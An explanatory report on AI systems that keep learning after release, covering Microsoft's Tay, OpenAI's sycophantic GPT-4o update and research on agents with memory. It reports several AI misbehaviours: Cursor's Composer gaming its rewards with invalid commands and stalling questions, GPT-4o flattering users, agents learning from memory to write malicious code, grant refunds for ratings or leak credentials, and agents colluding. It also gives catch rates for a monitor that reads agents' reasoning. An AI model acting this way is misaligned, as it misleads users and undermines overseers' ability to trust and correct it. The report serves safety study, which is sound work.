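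AI judges could make both teaching and checking much cheaper, but they did worse than people on this benchmark. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60 percent of the time, and most others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best on general tests of AI agents. By the formula for evidence, one judgement that is right 77 percent of the time provides about as much evidence as eight that are right 60 percent of the time. But asking one model eight times doesn't give eight independent judgements, because the model will repeat its biases. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the proposals.

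Fable 5's score rose from 48 percent at its lowest reasoning effort to 60 percent at its highest. Seeing a few examples of the experts' preferences helped some models but not others. When Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations, they found that models given examples had often learned to rely on crude proxies for good judgement, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Developers could automate much of the teaching and checking where an experiment or a program can settle the answer. Good conduct is often more like the proposals in TASTE, where the only standard is what thoughtful people would say. A sample-efficient learner could reduce the number of these judgements needed for teaching from 100,000 to a few hundred, but confirming that it fails less than once in 100,000 cases would still take about 300,000 judgements.

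## What deployed systems that keep learning have shown

Those judgements would describe the system as it was during the tests. They would go out of date if the system kept learning from its users, and faster learning would make this happen sooner. Suppose a manager watches one waiter for months, then sends identical copies of him to a thousand restaurants. On the first evening, the manager knows how every copy will behave. If changing a habit takes forty corrections, that knowledge is still accurate a week later. If it takes only one, a copy whose first guest complained about slow service may already be hurrying people out, while a copy whose first guest tipped him for chatting may be neglecting his other tables.

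### How far today's models learn after release

The leading public models learn very little after release. Developers freeze the weights at that point, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and when Claude appears to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* distinguishes such notes from true continual learning, in which users' corrections change the weights. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant whose weights after six months differ from the ones its developers evaluated.

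Saved notes can still change how a model behaves, because the model learns from whatever is in its prompt and the notes return to the prompt in task after task. Some AI agents also write instructions and small programs for their own later use. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that better use of memory will become a useful substitute for continual learning over 2026 and 2027. According to the essay, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 still brings up notes when they're irrelevant, while Claude ignores an irrelevant one.

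Developers can also collect users' reactions, train on them and release a new version. The weights then change in steps, and the developer can test each version before users see it.

### Three products that learned from their users

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It withdrew Tay within a day, after users had steered it into posting racist and abusive messages. On 25 March Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, wrote that a coordinated group had exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked, although it had tested Tay and already ran a similar chatbot for millions of people in China. Tay is weak evidence about learning, even though it is the usual example of a system that learned bad behaviour from its users. Some of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, and Microsoft didn't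 explain how much of the rest Tay had learned from users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, later withdrawn, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

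OpenAI's own tests had mostly gone well, and users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went by the users' reactions. Adding more users wouldn't have fixed the trial, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn those same ratings. When the same kind of judgement is used to train and test a system, the test counts errors in that judgement as successes.

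OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault that lasted less than a week could reach many people.

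Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its model Composer much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace it would release more than 1,700 versions a year, far too many for anyone to judge 300,000 trials of each. To make each version, Cursor turns users' reactions to the current one into rewards, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, and runs automatic tests. In a trial of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

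Composer also learned to game its rewards in two ways. It has to issue commands in a set format to act on a user's files, and Cursor at first left examples with invalid commands out of the training data. Composer learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

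Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Their argument is plausible for code, which often fails visibly, but GPT-4o's users were asking for advice, and many of them rewarded the flattery.

These cases show that a system can go wrong within hours or days of reaching users, even when a large company has tested it. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because companies have little reason to publish long accounts of updates that went well. They also show little about sample efficiency, since user feedback is so noisy that Cursor needs billions of tokens for each new version.

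### Agents that learn from a few tasks

Experiments on agents with lasting memory come closer to fast learning. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool when solving maths problems. They then gave it zero to five easy problems, followed by hard ones, with a record of its earlier choices and rewards in the prompt. The penalty for using the tool was half a point larger than for reasoning without it, so using it on an easy problem the model would have solved anyway only lowered the score. A right answer to a hard problem earned five points, so using the tool there raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points.

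| Easy problems beforehand | Tool use on hard problems, original model | Tool use on hard problems, after training to use the tool | Hard problems the trained model got right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45.2% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 38.2% | 32.5% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 22.3% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 24.8% | 17.2% | 45.2% |

Five easy problems more than undid the model's training to use a calculator. Solving easy problems without the calculator is consistent with both "skip the tool when the problem is easy" and "skip the tool", and the model moved towards the second rule. Using a calculator isn't a moral value, but if a developer had tested this habit before release, the results would no longer have been accurate five tasks later.

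*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents' safety also declined. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

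The decline can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and then treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. With only ten test questions, each answer moves the score by ten percentage points, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. But a check at round 50 would have given no warning. The same team also tracked models that trained their own weights on self-generated tasks. Their safety declined gradually over 200 steps, which would give a developer more time to notice.

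### Is memory to blame?

An agent's failures may increase because its work has become harder, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on the real mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails became more sensitive as the company's troubles grew, and violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory.

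To separate the two causes, the researchers asked the same 40 questions after every 200 interactions, without letting the agent remember the questions. They counted a violation only if an agent without memory handled the same question safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored note. In simulated medical and university offices, the violation rate rose as memory grew for most of the eight memory designs, reaching 30 to 50 percent for the worst. A design that recalled mainly recent events stayed at around 10 to 20 percent. The researchers had chosen questions likely to cause trouble, so the rates don't show how often a real office assistant would fail.

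One failure resembles learning from very few examples. An assistant had seen one email promising an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another promising a colleague £25,000. Its memory condensed these amounts into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

Even unrelated notes can make an agent less safe. The team gave agents that work on a user's computer up to 20,000 tokens of notes about routine software work, then tested whether they would expose passwords and other credentials. Violations increased with the length of the notes in all seven combinations of model and software. GPT-5.4's violations reached two in 20 tests with one program and six in 20 with another. No agent said it was doing anything unsafe.

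*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with identical agents that could not. Each agent did five ordinary personal-assistant tasks and then took five safety tests. The self-updating agents completed 47.2 percent of the test tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for the others. But they failed the safety criteria on 316 of 720 tests, while the others failed on none.

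That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests that the fixed agent would pass and the self-updating one would fail. Counting every version of a task they tried along the way gives a fairer comparison. Over 3,435 attempts each, the self-updating agents failed 32 percent of the time and the fixed agents 24 percent. The difference is real, but it is eight percentage points instead of 44, and even these tasks came from a search for failures.

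### Safeguards that partly worked

Simple precautions only partly restored safety in these experiments. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 54.4 percent to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent.

Das and colleagues instead had a program monitor the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 wrote before acting. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 percent of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55 percent of those that came from tools. One agent, for example, had written a tool that left private details visible by default. An agent using such a tool can leak those details even when its reasoning shows no sign of harm.

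None of these experiments varied sample efficiency, and comparing the models doesn't reveal its effect either. Claude Haiku 4.5 deteriorated faster than the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 as their notes grew. But when Shao and colleagues tested whether agents would copy profitable shortcuts from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, was the most susceptible of the seven tested, and GPT-5 was the least.

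### Releasing a capable teenager

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, would make learning after release the main plan. In November 2025 he told Patel that a superintelligence would not need to know how to do every job when it is released. He imagined "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which would join the economy and learn to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error. He expected that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

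Part of the case for releasing AI gradually is that people find it hard to prepare for something they have never seen. Sutskever said he had come to put more weight on gradual release because even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will be. Patel added that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever also suggested that AI's fragile grasp of human values may be another case of unreliable generalisation. If so, a learner that generalised as well as a person might also acquire values more dependably, though he said nobody yet knows whether it would.

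The comparison with aeroplanes is imperfect because two aircraft of the same model stay nearly the same after they leave the factory, so airlines everywhere can learn what to repair from a crash investigation in one country. Two copies of Sutskever's teenager that had spent a year in different hospitals might have different faults. Mistakes would also be harder to undo. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o's update because everyone shared one model and the company still had the previous week's version. Restoring a copy that had worked as a doctor to last year's version would also erase a year of medical experience.

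Copies could avoid becoming different from each other by pooling what they learn. Patel thinks this could make the combined system superintelligent even if nobody improved the learning algorithm, because people can't merge their minds in this way. He called the prospect "very precarious". A related worry is that one company would end up with all the skills. In response, Sutskever predicted that competing companies' systems would specialise. He also wished for a cap on the power of the strongest systems but wasn't sure how to impose one.

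When copies pool what they learn, one copy's mistake can spread to all of them. Suppose each of the thousand waiters has a one in a thousand chance per month of learning some harmful rule. If they don't share lessons, about one restaurant a month is affected on average. If every lesson goes to every copy, there is a 63 percent chance each month that all thousand restaurants are affected. A correction would spread just as widely, provided somebody noticed the problem.

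Han and colleagues observed a small version of this with eight agents that could choose to collude. Every agent saw what the others had done and earned. In one setup, collusion paid off if four agents joined in. Training against collusion had cut its initial rate from 76.8 to 35.7 percent, but the rate climbed again over the next rounds as the agents saw collusion succeed. When six or eight agents were needed, early attempts failed and discouraged the others. The researchers had designed the game to reward collusion, so the experiment shows how a profitable habit can spread, not how likely one is to arise.

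A developer could share only the lessons that several copies had learned independently. This would stop most one-off mistakes from spreading but, like voting among models, would also discard correct lessons about rare cases. It would not stop mistakes that users everywhere reward, such as flattery.
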